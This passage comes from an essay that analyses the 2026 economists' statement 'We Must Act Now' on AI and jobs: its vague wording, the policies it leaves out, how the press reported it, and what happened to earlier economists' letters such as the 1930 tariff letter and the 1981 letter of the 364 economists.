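The 2015 letter that Brynjolfsson helped to write did recommend policies. The version in MIT Technology Review claims a strong consensus that its "basic public policy changes", in areas such as education, infrastructure and immigration, would quickly help the economy and its workers. McAfee wrote in *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2015) that one of the letter's main goals was to advocate a set of policies. *Worried about the robots eating our jobs?* (2015) reproduces the letter's underlying agenda, which starts with education.

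The letter is less specific than McAfee's description suggests. It lists immigration as an area for change without specifying whether to admit more people or fewer. Its recommendations also leave out contested subjects. On the tax and transfer system and public investment, the aim was only to "start a conversation". Basic income and wage subsidies appear in the accompanying research agenda as policies whose effects economists should try to understand.

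They could recommend even this much partly because the group was small. Brynjolfsson's invitation to later supporters, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, describes a meeting in Silicon Valley whose participants agreed on the problem and decided to draft a letter. Sixteen people can argue over a sentence until they all accept it. Organisers who want 200 signatures can negotiate with a few important people, as they did with Acemoglu, but everyone else has to sign the text as written or decline.

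The signatories also had little to lose from the recommendations. Many of the sixteen ran or invested in technology companies, which would gain from more basic research and better-educated workers. The measures did not depend on any forecast either, because better schools and roads are useful whether computers replace many workers or few.

The organisers of the 2026 statement could likewise have asked for measures worth having however fast AI progresses, though they may have thought such measures too small for a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. They could also have asked governments to collect the better data that Brynjolfsson wanted. Few of the economists who signed would have refused to sign over that request, so the fear of losing signatories does not fully explain why the text is so general.

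### Uncertainty as a reason to name no policy

The better defence is that nobody yet knows enough to choose. Lichtenberg described the statement as a demand for the means to see clearly, made by people who admit that they cannot, and not as a policy platform. The dispute over AI exposure shows how this could matter in practice. Suppose a government wants to insure the wages of workers in highly exposed jobs. It would have to choose among the five measures that Torsten Slok compared:

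- records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude;
- similar records for Microsoft's Copilot;
- experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace;
- ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task;
- mentions of AI skills in job advertisements.

The measures disagree most about the jobs thought to be at greatest risk, so the choice of measure would decide whether many of the likeliest claimants got any money. If signatories called for the insurance now, nobody could list the people it would benefit.

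Other policies require much less knowledge. Platformer mentions the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, who has called for an overhaul of unemployment insurance and for public money to help people who lose their jobs move. Both would help people after they had lost work, whatever the cause, so no one would have to predict which occupations were in danger. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested wage insurance and incentives for employers to hire younger workers. The organisers therefore had specific policies to choose from, and uncertainty about AI justifies leaving out only some of them.

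Uncertainty is also an awkward reason for this statement to leave out specific policies, because Korinek argued for the statement by saying that nobody can safely wait for certainty. If he is right, economists will have to support particular measures before the evidence is complete, and leaving measures out of a letter until the evidence improves is the kind of waiting he argued against. The organisers could reply that research is a form of action and that institutions take time to plan. That reply works for the first half of their third point, but not for the second half, which asks people to start building now.

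### Agreeing on the aim first

Another defence is that people can usefully agree on an aim before they agree on the means. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in October 2025 in which supporters of the Superintelligence statement argued this. The policy writer Dean Ball had called the statement counterproductive. He thought that any real version of the ban would need a global body with alarming powers, and that people would not enjoy signing a text that spelled this out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of intent shows people that others care, and that they can then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

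Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. This is the important point, although Mowshowitz doubted that it was relevant. Agreement on an aim is useful if most of those who agreed would accept at least one way of achieving it, but they have agreed on very little if every way would be worse than the problem. Factory inspectors could enforce a minimum working age with powers that most people would accept. Ball and Tegmark disagreed about whether anyone could enforce a ban on superintelligence without unacceptable harm, and a shorter or longer text would not have settled that.

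The exchange also shows how hard it is to predict which wording will lose support. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had asked for a permanent ban. He said he objected to the condition for lifting the ban, because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, as he had assumed that the drafters added the condition to please people like Ball.

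Mowshowitz had a more practical reason for avoiding specific demands. He refused to sign the Pause letter in 2023, and he complains that critics have used it ever since against anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. A text that proposes no policies gives critics fewer demands to attribute to people who never made them.

### Signing for policies that come later

Smith had almost the opposite worry, that signing a text without policies would attach his name to "unknown policy proposals" published later. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong republished his essay as *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026). Smith said he would consider signing if the organisers added specific policies, so in his case vagueness lost a possible signature.

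Earlier letters suggest he had some reason to worry. The Future of Life Institute published a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April 2023, about three weeks after the Pause letter. The letter's web page now links to the paper just above the list of signatories, many of whom signed before the paper existed. The carbon statement and the 2015 letter also had companion documents with further details. Such documents help keep a letter short, but readers can easily assume that everyone who signed the letter also supports the companion.

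Even without a companion document, other people can restate what the signatories agreed to. The signatories called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release described this as a call to begin building "the policies and institutions needed" for AI to complement people. Two days later, Buie-Moltz described the signatories as calling for "more research and preparation". The first description is slightly stronger than the text and the second slightly weaker, and no signatory had to approve either.

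DeLong was more suspicious than Smith. He thought that people who open a conversation by insisting that "we must do something" usually have a particular plan that they could not win support for at the start. The statement looked to him like "some kind of marketing funnel for one faction's agenda". But he did not know which faction or what agenda, and the organisers' own comments point to several. The idea that Smith objected to most was also already public, since Acemoglu had published a book about it.

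DeLong also softened his objection by saying that he might have signed if someone had asked him, because the statement was "such a slender thing". He would still have complained about the phrase "must act now to understand". His preferred order was "Thought first. Rough consensus second. Action third." He thought that economists needed to know much more about what AI would be able to do before they could judge its effects, which is close to the organisers' case for research.

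Organisers could avoid some of these problems by letting people endorse each measure separately. In the example of 400 willing people and three measures with 60 per cent support each, all 400 would sign the core statement and 240 would sign each measure. Smith could have signed only the parts he agreed with, and nobody could later have credited him with the rest. But readers would also see where the signatories disagreed. A letter with 400 names on the core statement and 56 beside a job guarantee would make a weaker headline than "We Must Act Now".

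## How the wording changes the way a letter is received

"We Must Act Now" proposes no policies, so people who disagreed about it argued mostly about its wording. Its forecasts use "may" once and "could" twice, but its demand uses "must". Signatories therefore endorse a firm demand for action now while committing to very little about what will happen.

That combination can be reasonable, since someone who thinks their house may burn down can also believe that they must insure it. But insurance is worth buying only if the premium is low compared with the likely loss, and the statement doesn't give the probability of the loss or the cost of the precaution.

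### The forecasts

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution indicates how large the change might be, but not whether to fear it. In an interview on the Cato Institute podcast, John Cochrane used the same period to reassure people. When automated looms arrived in Britain, skilled weavers lost wages, but the industry employed many more people and clothes became cheap. Korinek worries mainly about speed, so most of the alarm in the second point comes from the words "vastly shorter time frame".

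McAfee most doubted the letter's forecast that the economic change would take vastly less time than the Industrial Revolution. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he asked whether this meant years instead of decades, and said he did not expect AI to transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. The letter does not commit its signatories to that date. Its ten-year timeframe applies only to AI becoming more powerful, and a signatory who expects the economic change to take 25 years could still call that vastly shorter than the Industrial Revolution.

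The second point also mentions job displacement before living standards. The order makes no logical difference, but McAfee thought it would affect public opinion. He recalled the economist Alan Blinder admitting that economists had lost the public debate about free trade, and feared they would also lose the one about technological progress. Cochrane called job loss "the non-economist's first worry about any new technology", one that economists usually try to calm. The organisers could answer that a text asking people to prepare should begin with what they need to prepare for.

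The third point asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand AI's economics and to build institutions, but does not divide the work among them. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, an essay on Substack, argues that the real audience is politicians, because senior academics and AI companies could pay for more research without a public letter.

### How readers understand "may" and "could"

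The best evidence on probability words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives these words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance above 66 per cent, "very likely" above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" below 10 per cent.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, most of them from an IPCC report, that used words such as "very likely". The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey and gave a lowest and highest possible value. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent, but only 3 per cent of the volunteers who saw no definitions gave a range entirely above that level. Among those who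 could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, only 6 per cent gave such a range.

Most of the errors were in the same direction. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one.

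"May" and "could" have no official definition. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) studied how people use and interpret such verbs. In five experiments, participants looked at graphs and statements about future warming, sea level and similar subjects. They used "can" for the most extreme outcomes shown, however improbable. Yet they also believed that an outcome described with "can" had a substantial chance of happening. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and with "could" and "may".

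The statement's second point fits that pattern closely, since it uses "could" about a transformation larger than any in history. Forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues imply that economists give growth on that scale a chance of perhaps a few per cent. An economist who believes this can sign the sentence honestly while a reader thinks the chance is closer to a third, and neither would notice the difference. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone gives a word the same meaning.

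Adding numbers to probability words helps readers understand them somewhat better. In the multinational study, some participants saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 40 per cent of that group understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with 27 per cent of those who saw the words alone.

However, organisers have a reason to avoid numerical probabilities. Vague terms can accommodate disagreement between experts, as Budescu and colleagues point out, and there is plenty of disagreement among 200 signatories. Organisers could keep "may" in the text but also ask each signatory for a probability and publish the spread of answers.

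### McAfee's version

McAfee rewrote the statement in 82 words. He kept its three points, its three groups of people, its call for research and the phrase "must act now", so he did not object to its urgency. The table compares the passages he changed with his versions and gives the probable effect of each change on who would sign.

| Subject | The statement | McAfee's version | Probable effect on signatories |
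|---|---|---|---|
| AI's power in ten years | "may become" radically greater | "is likely to become" radically greater | Loses those who think it possible but improbable |
| Scale of the change | Larger than the Industrial Revolution | Like earlier world-changing technologies | Gains those who expect a large but familiar kind of change |
| Speed | "vastly shorter time frame" | Benefits and shocks "might come quickly" | Gains those who expect slow adoption |
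| Benefits and harms | AI "could" bring risks such as job displacement, and opportunities | AI "will" bring major gains in living standards, and also risks, harms and disruptions | Loses those who doubt that most people will share the gains |
| What to build | Incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI | Capabilities to respond to AI's challenges | Gains opponents of intervention, loses supporters of steering |

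McAfee wrote that he had copied the first point outright, but he had changed its verb. Under the IPCC's definition, signatories could agree to "likely" only if they put the chance above 66 per cent. The difference would probably seem smaller to readers than to signatories, because people tend to read "likely" as weaker than intended and "may" as stronger.

The change from "could" to "will" also alters the argument. In the original, AI may do little economic good or harm. McAfee presents both as certain and uses his most tentative verb, "might", for the speed. He also begins the third point with "So", which makes the duty to act a consequence of the forecast, whereas the original states the two without linking them.

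His version leaves out jobs completely. That would please Cochrane, but it would also remove the subject that interested reporters most.

Acemoglu would almost certainly have refused to sign this text. It omits the clause he cared about most, and he could hardly promise major gains after telling the Clark Center that he did not expect AI to raise growth substantially within ten years. Henderson, who accepted the first two points of the original and disliked "steer", could probably have signed. Cochrane might still have refused, because he also objected to the call for research. The rewrite would have drawn more free-market economists but fewer surprising names. These are guesses, since McAfee collected no signatures. He also changed five things at once, so an organiser who wanted to know which change mattered most would have to test each one separately.

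McAfee calls steering "upstream governance", meaning that governments act before they know what AI's effects will be. He would rather they prepared to act quickly once they know. A reader of his essay replied that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade, so waiting would mean no federal action at all. A slow legislature is a weakness in McAfee's plan, especially since he expects that shocks might come quickly. But steering would depend on the same legislature, which would have to act with less information.

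### The dispute over "steer"

Acemoglu's own case for steering is much more detailed than the statement. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change and argue that only one, the creation of new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers.

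Their main example is aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline could buy:

- The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide someone with no specialised training through each repair. Airlines stop paying for skills they no longer need, so mechanics' pay falls.
- The Assistant helps a trained mechanic decide which tests to run, advises on repairs and does the paperwork. Mechanics can take on harder problems.
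- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with too few experts.

Developers could build any of these with similar technology, and they could predict fairly well which would make skills worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms will build too many tools like the Automator because companies expect higher returns from automation, past choices of technology make similar ones easier, and AI researchers treat machines that exceed all human abilities as their highest goal. Cochrane complained that nobody had identified a market failure that would justify steering. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, published five months before the statement, identifies several, though economists could argue about whether the researchers' ideology counts as one.

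The paper also explains why helpful tools should be easier to build than automatic systems. An automatic system must work almost perfectly because nobody is there to correct it, whereas a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis without being infallible. The argument works well for today's AI, but it gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, which the statement's first point predicts will happen.

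Noah Smith replied that inventors cannot know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power in 1765, and the more uses a technology has, the harder the prediction becomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who understood AI as well as anyone, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed. Smith concluded that a panel of experts choosing which research to encourage would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

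The example of the mechanics partly supports Smith. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that their imaginary Assistant could hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices do some of their work, depending on how airlines use it. If even they are uncertain about its effect, officials will struggle to predict the effects of real tools.

But Smith's argument applies mainly to officials who pick projects, and Acemoglu wants other measures as well. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an August interview in which he called for new tax rules for capital gains and wages, limits on the dominance of large technology companies and a stronger voice for workers. If the tax code favours machines over employees, a government can remove that advantage without predicting which inventions will replace workers. Smith could answer that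 higher taxes on capital would also discourage investment in tools that help workers, but that objection is about the tax's side effects rather than anyone's ability to predict the future.

Henderson and Cochrane worry more about who would steer AI. When Cochrane reads that AI should benefit society, he asks who decides what counts as a benefit, people spending their own money or a bureaucracy captured by a political movement. He thinks governments mostly slow new technologies to protect someone, as when officials defend taxi firms against Uber. He also expects censorship of chatbots. He thinks a regulator who had to approve each model before release would begin by asking it about the 2020 election or Tiananmen Square.

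Cochrane said it was very hard to think of a government that had steered a new technology well. When his host, Ryan Bourne, suggested the advance orders for mRNA vaccines, Cochrane agreed that this was "a great one". Advance orders are an incentive, the first item on the statement's list, so Cochrane accepts some steering in practice. But he doubts that officials told in general terms to steer AI would choose tools like advance orders over permits and bans, which the statement does not rule out.

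Bourne had a separate objection to the words "complements humans". He argued that much long-run productivity growth comes from machines replacing human labour, so a government that discourages replacement may also discourage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree. They describe automation as often desirable, and give the example of people with diabetes, who can now measure their own blood glucose cheaply, a task that once required an expert. They want more technology that complements humans, but the statement does not specify how much automation its signatories would accept.

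*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) models how governments should guide innovation for workers' benefit. Both economists signed the statement, and one was an organiser. In their model, steering helps more when the social safety net is less efficient, because a government that could cheaply compensate people who lose out would have less need to change the technology. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering rise at first, but past a critical point they fall and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

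Given that result, "steer" suits a moderately disruptive future better than the most extreme one. The 88-word statement raises the possibility of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and offers steering as the response. But if the transformation devalued labour enough, it would be better, under Korinek and Stiglitz's model, to rely more on redistribution, which the statement does not mention.

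Both sides of the dispute accept that the future is unknown. In an earlier essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane quotes Acemoglu's warning that disrupting complex social and economic relations can have "all kinds of unforeseen consequences" as an example of the thinking he opposes. Acemoglu concludes that societies should pay more attention before the next disruption, while Cochrane concludes that they should wait until they can see a problem. The choice depends largely on which mistakes are harder to undo. Waiting could do lasting harm if early investment locks the industry into replacing workers, but so could acting early if the rules stay in force for a generation, as Cochrane thinks they did with nuclear power.

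### What the press made of the text

Most reporters presented the statement as a warning, an admission of ignorance or a call for regulation, although it does not contain the words "warn", "admit" or "regulation".

The Washington Examiner and Axios both described the economists' letter as a warning. The Associated Press headline on the ABC News site paired "we must act now" with "job displacement risks". The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* added that this window was "closing fast", an image that does not appear in the letter's 88 words. But the organisers had encouraged such headlines. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's own press release used "warns" and quoted Korinek's remark about arriving too late.

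Lichtenberg reported in Fortune that economists "admit they're flying blind", and The Next Web called the statement "a confession". The statement says that people must act to understand AI's economics, which implies that its signatories do not fully understand it. The stronger images came from the organisers' comments, including Cunningham's line about driving in the fog and an earlier remark by Brynjolfsson about flying blind.

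Fortune changed the message by mistakenly crediting Cunningham's line about fog to Korinek. The article introduced the quotation as "straight from the top of the economics profession" and made Korinek sound preoccupied with uncertainty, although Korinek argues in the release against waiting for certainty. It also left out the next sentence, in which Cunningham called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity.

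Other outlets turned the text into a policy demand. SiliconANGLE described it as a call for a "new regulatory approach" and for economists and technology experts to contribute to "the regulatory push". In a human resources magazine, Wilson's (2026) *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* tied the demand more closely to its readers' work. The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg said the signatories were asking governments and technology leaders to create "policies and institutions". That phrase also appears in the Stanford release, so Reuters may have relied on the organisers' summary.

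Some summaries of the letter did not say that the economists had included themselves among those who should act. Reuters left economists out of that group in its opening summary, and the law firm CMS told clients that "governments, businesses, and policymakers" must prepare. Buie-Moltz, writing for Korinek's own business school, made the forecast milder by describing change "on the scale of" the Industrial Revolution rather than larger. The MIT Stone Center, whose co-directors signed the letter, quoted only the third point, which included the call for steering but none of the forecasts.

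*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* predicted that the caveats and the call to "understand" would be lost by the time the message reached politicians, leaving only the urge to do something. The coverage only partly supports this. The vague wording let each outlet choose its own emphasis. SiliconANGLE and Reuters played down the research, while Fortune and The Next Web stressed the uncertainty so much that the call to build institutions almost disappeared.

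McAfee's complaint about the order of risks and benefits has better support. None of the ten headlines from the seven news outlets above, Reuters, Wilson's magazine and CMS mentioned higher living standards. Headline writers prefer bad news, so the organisers might have got the same result even if they had put the gains first. A text that promised gains and did not mention jobs, like McAfee's, would have made such headlines harder to write, but perhaps fewer outlets would have covered it.

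### What gets an official's attention

Most of the experiments on wording used ordinary readers, but Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to test emails about AI on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the organisation. It also presented AI policy as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

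Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group, and stories by 34 per cent. Legislators were equally interested in the economic and ethical versions. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

"We Must Act Now" relies on experts' names to get attention, an approach the experiment did not test, and contains no story or findings. The economic and ethical versions got equal responses, which suggests that an economic subject gives a letter no automatic advantage with legislators, even though the public responds more to warnings about jobs than about extinction. However, the experiment measured clicks on a link, which are weak evidence of support for a bill.

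A message that attracts attention can also reduce support for the policy it promotes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Adding a moving account of a worker replaced by AI to an open letter might therefore interest more legislators but persuade fewer of them.

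Specific advice may be easier for a legislator to use. The political scientist Adam Zelizer said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who had not. That test wouldn't work for "We Must Act Now", because it gives legislators no bill to support or oppose.

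## What became of earlier letters by economists

A letter that fails to change a decision can still later put a subject on the political agenda, give allies something to cite, or alter the reputation of the signatories' profession. The table lists the most likely effects of four letters whose outcomes are known.

| Letter | Changed the decision? | Put the subject on the agenda? | Gave allies something to cite? | Changed economists' reputation? |
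|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, against a US tariff | No | No, Congress had debated it for over a year | Yes, for almost a century | Improved it later |
| 1964, on automation and incomes | Probably not | May have helped | Yes, for a time | Hardly, since few signatories were economists |
| 1981, against a British budget | No | No | Less than it gave opponents | Probably damaged it |
| 2019, for a US carbon tax | No | No, the idea was decades old | Yes | No clear change |

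### The tariff letter of 1930

In May 1930, 1,028 American economists asked Congress to reject the Smoot-Hawley bill, which raised tariffs on a wide range of imports, and President Herbert Hoover to veto it if it passed. The signers came from 179 colleges in 46 states, according to Papers Past's *High Tariff Policy*, a news cable of the time. Svenska Tribunen-Nyheter's *The Tariff Bill* (1930), an editorial in a Swedish-language American newspaper, noted that they included Republicans and Democrats, and economists from industry and trade unions. The blog An Economic Reality (2018) quotes an account that economics faculties were "practically at one" against the bill but would soon split over monetary policy, deficits and big business.

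Business leaders as well as economists asked Hoover for a veto. Time reported that Henry Ford had stayed overnight with Hoover to repeat that the bill was "an economic stupidity", and that the head of the Chase National Bank and several trade associations also opposed it. Hoover announced on 16 June, in his *Message regarding the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act* (1930), that he would approve the bill, and he signed it the next day.

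Hoover had campaigned in 1928 for higher tariffs on farm products. According to the trade historian Douglas Irwin, quoted in Cafe Hayek (2018), members of Congress then traded votes for one another's tariffs, and the final act helped to push the average rate on dutiable imports to nearly 50 per cent. A veto would have meant breaking with his party, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Herbert Hoover Signs the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act* attributes his decision to sign to party loyalty. The economists could warn Hoover that the tariff would do harm, but they could not make it easier for him to break with his party.

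Later research supports the economists' opposition to the Smoot-Hawley Act. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2022) found that American exports to countries that retaliated fell by 28 to 32 per cent. In their own letter against tariffs, Gramm and Summers, a former Republican senator and a former Democratic Treasury secretary, go further and argue that the act helped turn a stock market fall and a growing financial crisis into a worldwide depression. The fall in exports cannot establish that, because the financial crisis was also damaging the economy.

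The 1930 letter has been most useful to later opponents of tariffs. In 2018 the National Taxpayers Union's *NTU Tariffs Letter Signature Form* invited economists to warn President Trump against repeating the mistake of 1930. More than 1,100 signed, and the new text quoted many passages from the old one, according to Bloomberg's *Economists Invoke Great Depression in Warning to Trump on Trade*. Mises Wire's *It Really IS the 1930s All over Again* reported that an earlier group opposing restrictions on trade with China published an advertisement with exactly 1,028 names. Economist Writing Every Day's *Anti-Tariff Declaration* describes a more recent text that gathered more signatures than the original. Citing the precedent also failed to stop Trump from raising tariffs in 2018 and again in 2025.

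*An Economic Reality* also claims that the letter made it easier for Congress to pass the reciprocal trade bill of 1934, which let the president negotiate lower tariffs. That was a large change, since Congress had kept exclusive authority over tariffs from the Civil War until 1930 (Irwin 1998, *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*). But by 1934 the Democrats had won the presidency and both houses of Congress, which could explain the law without the letter.

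### The automation memorandum of 1964

"The Triple Revolution" is the closest of the four letters in subject to "We Must Act Now". Its three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights. The signatories expected computers and self-regulating machines to do so much of the work that wages could no longer support most people. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

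Few of the people behind the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 were economists. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the three people who prepared the text as W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, the trade unionist Ralph Helstein and the writer Michael Harrington. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March, with copies to congressional leaders and the labour secretary. An assistant special counsel replied for the White House.

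Congress set up a national commission on automation later that year, but Johnson had already proposed it in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), dated 9 March, 13 days before the committee wrote to him. The memorandum might still have helped the proposal through Congress, though legislators had plenty of other advice. The record of the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) hearings lists letters from a Yale economist, the chairman of an aircraft company and the president of the machinists' union. It also reprints a report on automation by the president's own advisory committee on labour and management.

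In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected the forecast of mass joblessness. It concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell below 4 per cent that year. Yet the commission proposed a remedy similar to the memorandum's, recommending a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

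That helps to explain why the idea of a guaranteed income outlived the forecast. An ABC-CLIO list of historical documents includes a May 1968 statement by economists on guaranteed income. The memorandum may have helped keep the idea on the agenda, since publications as different as Advertising Age and the International Socialist Review printed it, and the Review called it "widely discussed". But Milton Friedman had proposed his own version, the negative income tax, in 1962, and his support was far more likely to impress conservatives.

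The forecast did not help the signatories' reputation. Within months, Life (1964) called them "far-out thinkers". The blog Work's New Age (2014) later noted that truly widespread joblessness had not arrived, partly because of growth in services that the committee had missed or played down, but warned against concluding that it never would.

### The 364 economists of 1981

On 10 March 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government raised taxes by £3.6 billion during a recession. Two Cambridge professors, Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, drafted a letter of protest to The Times, intending to sign it alone. So many colleagues wanted to join that the two sent a statement to every British university instead, as Neild recalls in *A letter from 1981* (2017), first published in 2012.

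The text that Hahn and Neild (1981) released as *Statement on Economic Policy* has four points:

1. Economic theory and evidence give no support to the belief that reducing demand will permanently control inflation and so bring an automatic recovery.
2. The government's policies will deepen the depression, erode the country's industrial base and threaten its social and political stability.
3. There are alternative policies.
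4. It is time to reject monetarism, which treats inflation as a result of growth in the money supply, and to consider urgently which alternative is best.

The 364 signatories included 76 present or past professors, most of the government's chief economic advisers since the war, and the president of the Royal Economic Society. Hahn and Neild told colleagues they had chosen wording that they hoped "will command wide agreement". Like the organisers of "We Must Act Now", they named no particular policy. In its reply, which Booth reprints in *Were 364 Economists All Wrong?* (2006), the government called it "conspicuous" that they could not specify an agreed alternative.

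Thatcher kept the budget. On 31 March, after a Conservative raised the subject, she told the House of Commons that the economists "did more damage to themselves than to anyone else" (Hansard, 1981). In *The Charge of the 364+1*, published in *The Spectator*, Mount (1981) observed that no Labour MP had even mentioned the letter, although it attacked a government they opposed. He also thought it had arrived too late, because the government had been shaky a couple of weeks earlier but its morale had recovered by the end of March.

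The two sides have argued over who was right for more than forty years, partly because they define recovery differently. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The 1981 Budget* dates the end of the recession to the second quarter of 1981, a quarter that began two days after the letter appeared. Nigel Lawson, later chancellor, called the timing "exquisite", according to Standpoint.

Stephen Nickell, one of the 364, replied in Booth's collection that a depression can deepen while output rises. If an economy that can normally grow by 2 per cent a year grows by only 1 per cent, output falls further below what the economy could produce, and unemployment will probably rise. By the OECD's measure, British unemployment rose until 1983, when it peaked at 12.5 per cent, and stayed at 11 per cent or more until 1987. Nickell concluded that the forecast was correct. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, in *Fiscal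 tightening in UK recessions* (Mainly Macro, 2019), likewise dates the recovery to 1983, because he counts only growth faster than the past trend as recovery.

Even on that definition, someone has to show that the budget caused the delay. Tim Congdon, one of the government's supporters in 1981, found that growth in the money supply continued to predict demand after 1980, but changes in the government's budget balance did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a central bank cuts interest rates whenever the government raises taxes, the two can cancel out, and the statistics will show no link even though taxes affect demand. Wren-Lewis thinks the budget delayed recovery by nearly two years and that the recovery came partly because the government soon reversed most of the tightening. Congdon (2006), in *The 364 Economists and the 1981 Budget*, maintained that Nickell was wrong.

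The government's best argument is that inflation fell from a peak of 18 per cent in 1980 to 5 per cent in 1984, by Neild's figures, although Nickell points out that it was back at 7.6 per cent by 1990. Neild still defended the letter's theoretical points but conceded that the recession had not deepened as much as the letter predicted. He thought the two sides might call it "Quits". He also credited Thatcher with a hard dose of deflation and with trade union reform, both of which he now thought necessary, but believed she had kept up the deflation for too long.

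Nickell defends only part of the statement. Even in 1981 he disliked the theory behind the first and fourth points, and he signed because the letter was "the only show in town". Critics have nevertheless treated the signatories as a single school of thought that was proved wrong.

People have long cited the letter as a reason not to trust economists. The Campaign for Independent Britain's *Can so many economists get it wrong* used it to dismiss warnings about leaving the European Union, and Hartwich (2022) still held in *Truss' reverse-Thatcher moment* that Thatcher was right to ignore it. Wren-Lewis believes that a false story about the 364 signatories helped sustain the spending cuts that began in 2010. Prospect's *False economic assumptions* suggests instead that events after 1981 changed the minds of leading British economists, 20 of whom called in 2010 for a credible plan to eliminate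 the deficit.

Mount attributed the letter's poor reception to economists' already low standing, so the letter may have revealed a weak reputation as well as damaging it. The signatories' careers did not suffer noticeably. Amartya Sen won a Nobel prize, Mervyn King became governor of the Bank of England, and Nickell joined the bank's interest-rate committee.

### The carbon dividends statement of 2019

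The carbon statement specified a tax and what to do with the revenue, so it avoided the weakness the government had found in the 1981 letter. According to the Climate Leadership Council, the original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and 15 former chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers, who had advised presidents of both parties from Gerald Ford to Barack Obama. Janet Yellen, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, called the statement "a major tipping point in U.S. climate policy" (Washington Examiner, *Top economists of both parties endorse carbon tax and dividend*).

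The Trump administration, which was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, did not adopt the plan. Members of Congress filed seven carbon tax bills in 2019, and none became law. Yellen became Treasury secretary in January 2021, in an administration that wanted to cut emissions. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress for the next two years but did not enact a carbon tax. Their main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied chiefly on subsidies for clean energy.

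A likely reason for this outcome is that voters notice a fuel tax more than they notice the cost of a subsidy. Economists' agreement does little to change that, judging by the survey in which news of their consensus raised support for a carbon tax by only three percentage points. Neither vague wording nor a lack of access to power can explain the outcome.

The carbon dividends statement did give campaigners something to cite. Students for Carbon Dividends' *The Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* (2019) presents the text alongside one economist's description of it as "the largest public declaration in the history of economics". If Congress returns to the idea, supporters can cite the list of signatories, as opponents of tariffs have been able to cite theirs since 1930.

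### Why success and failure prove little

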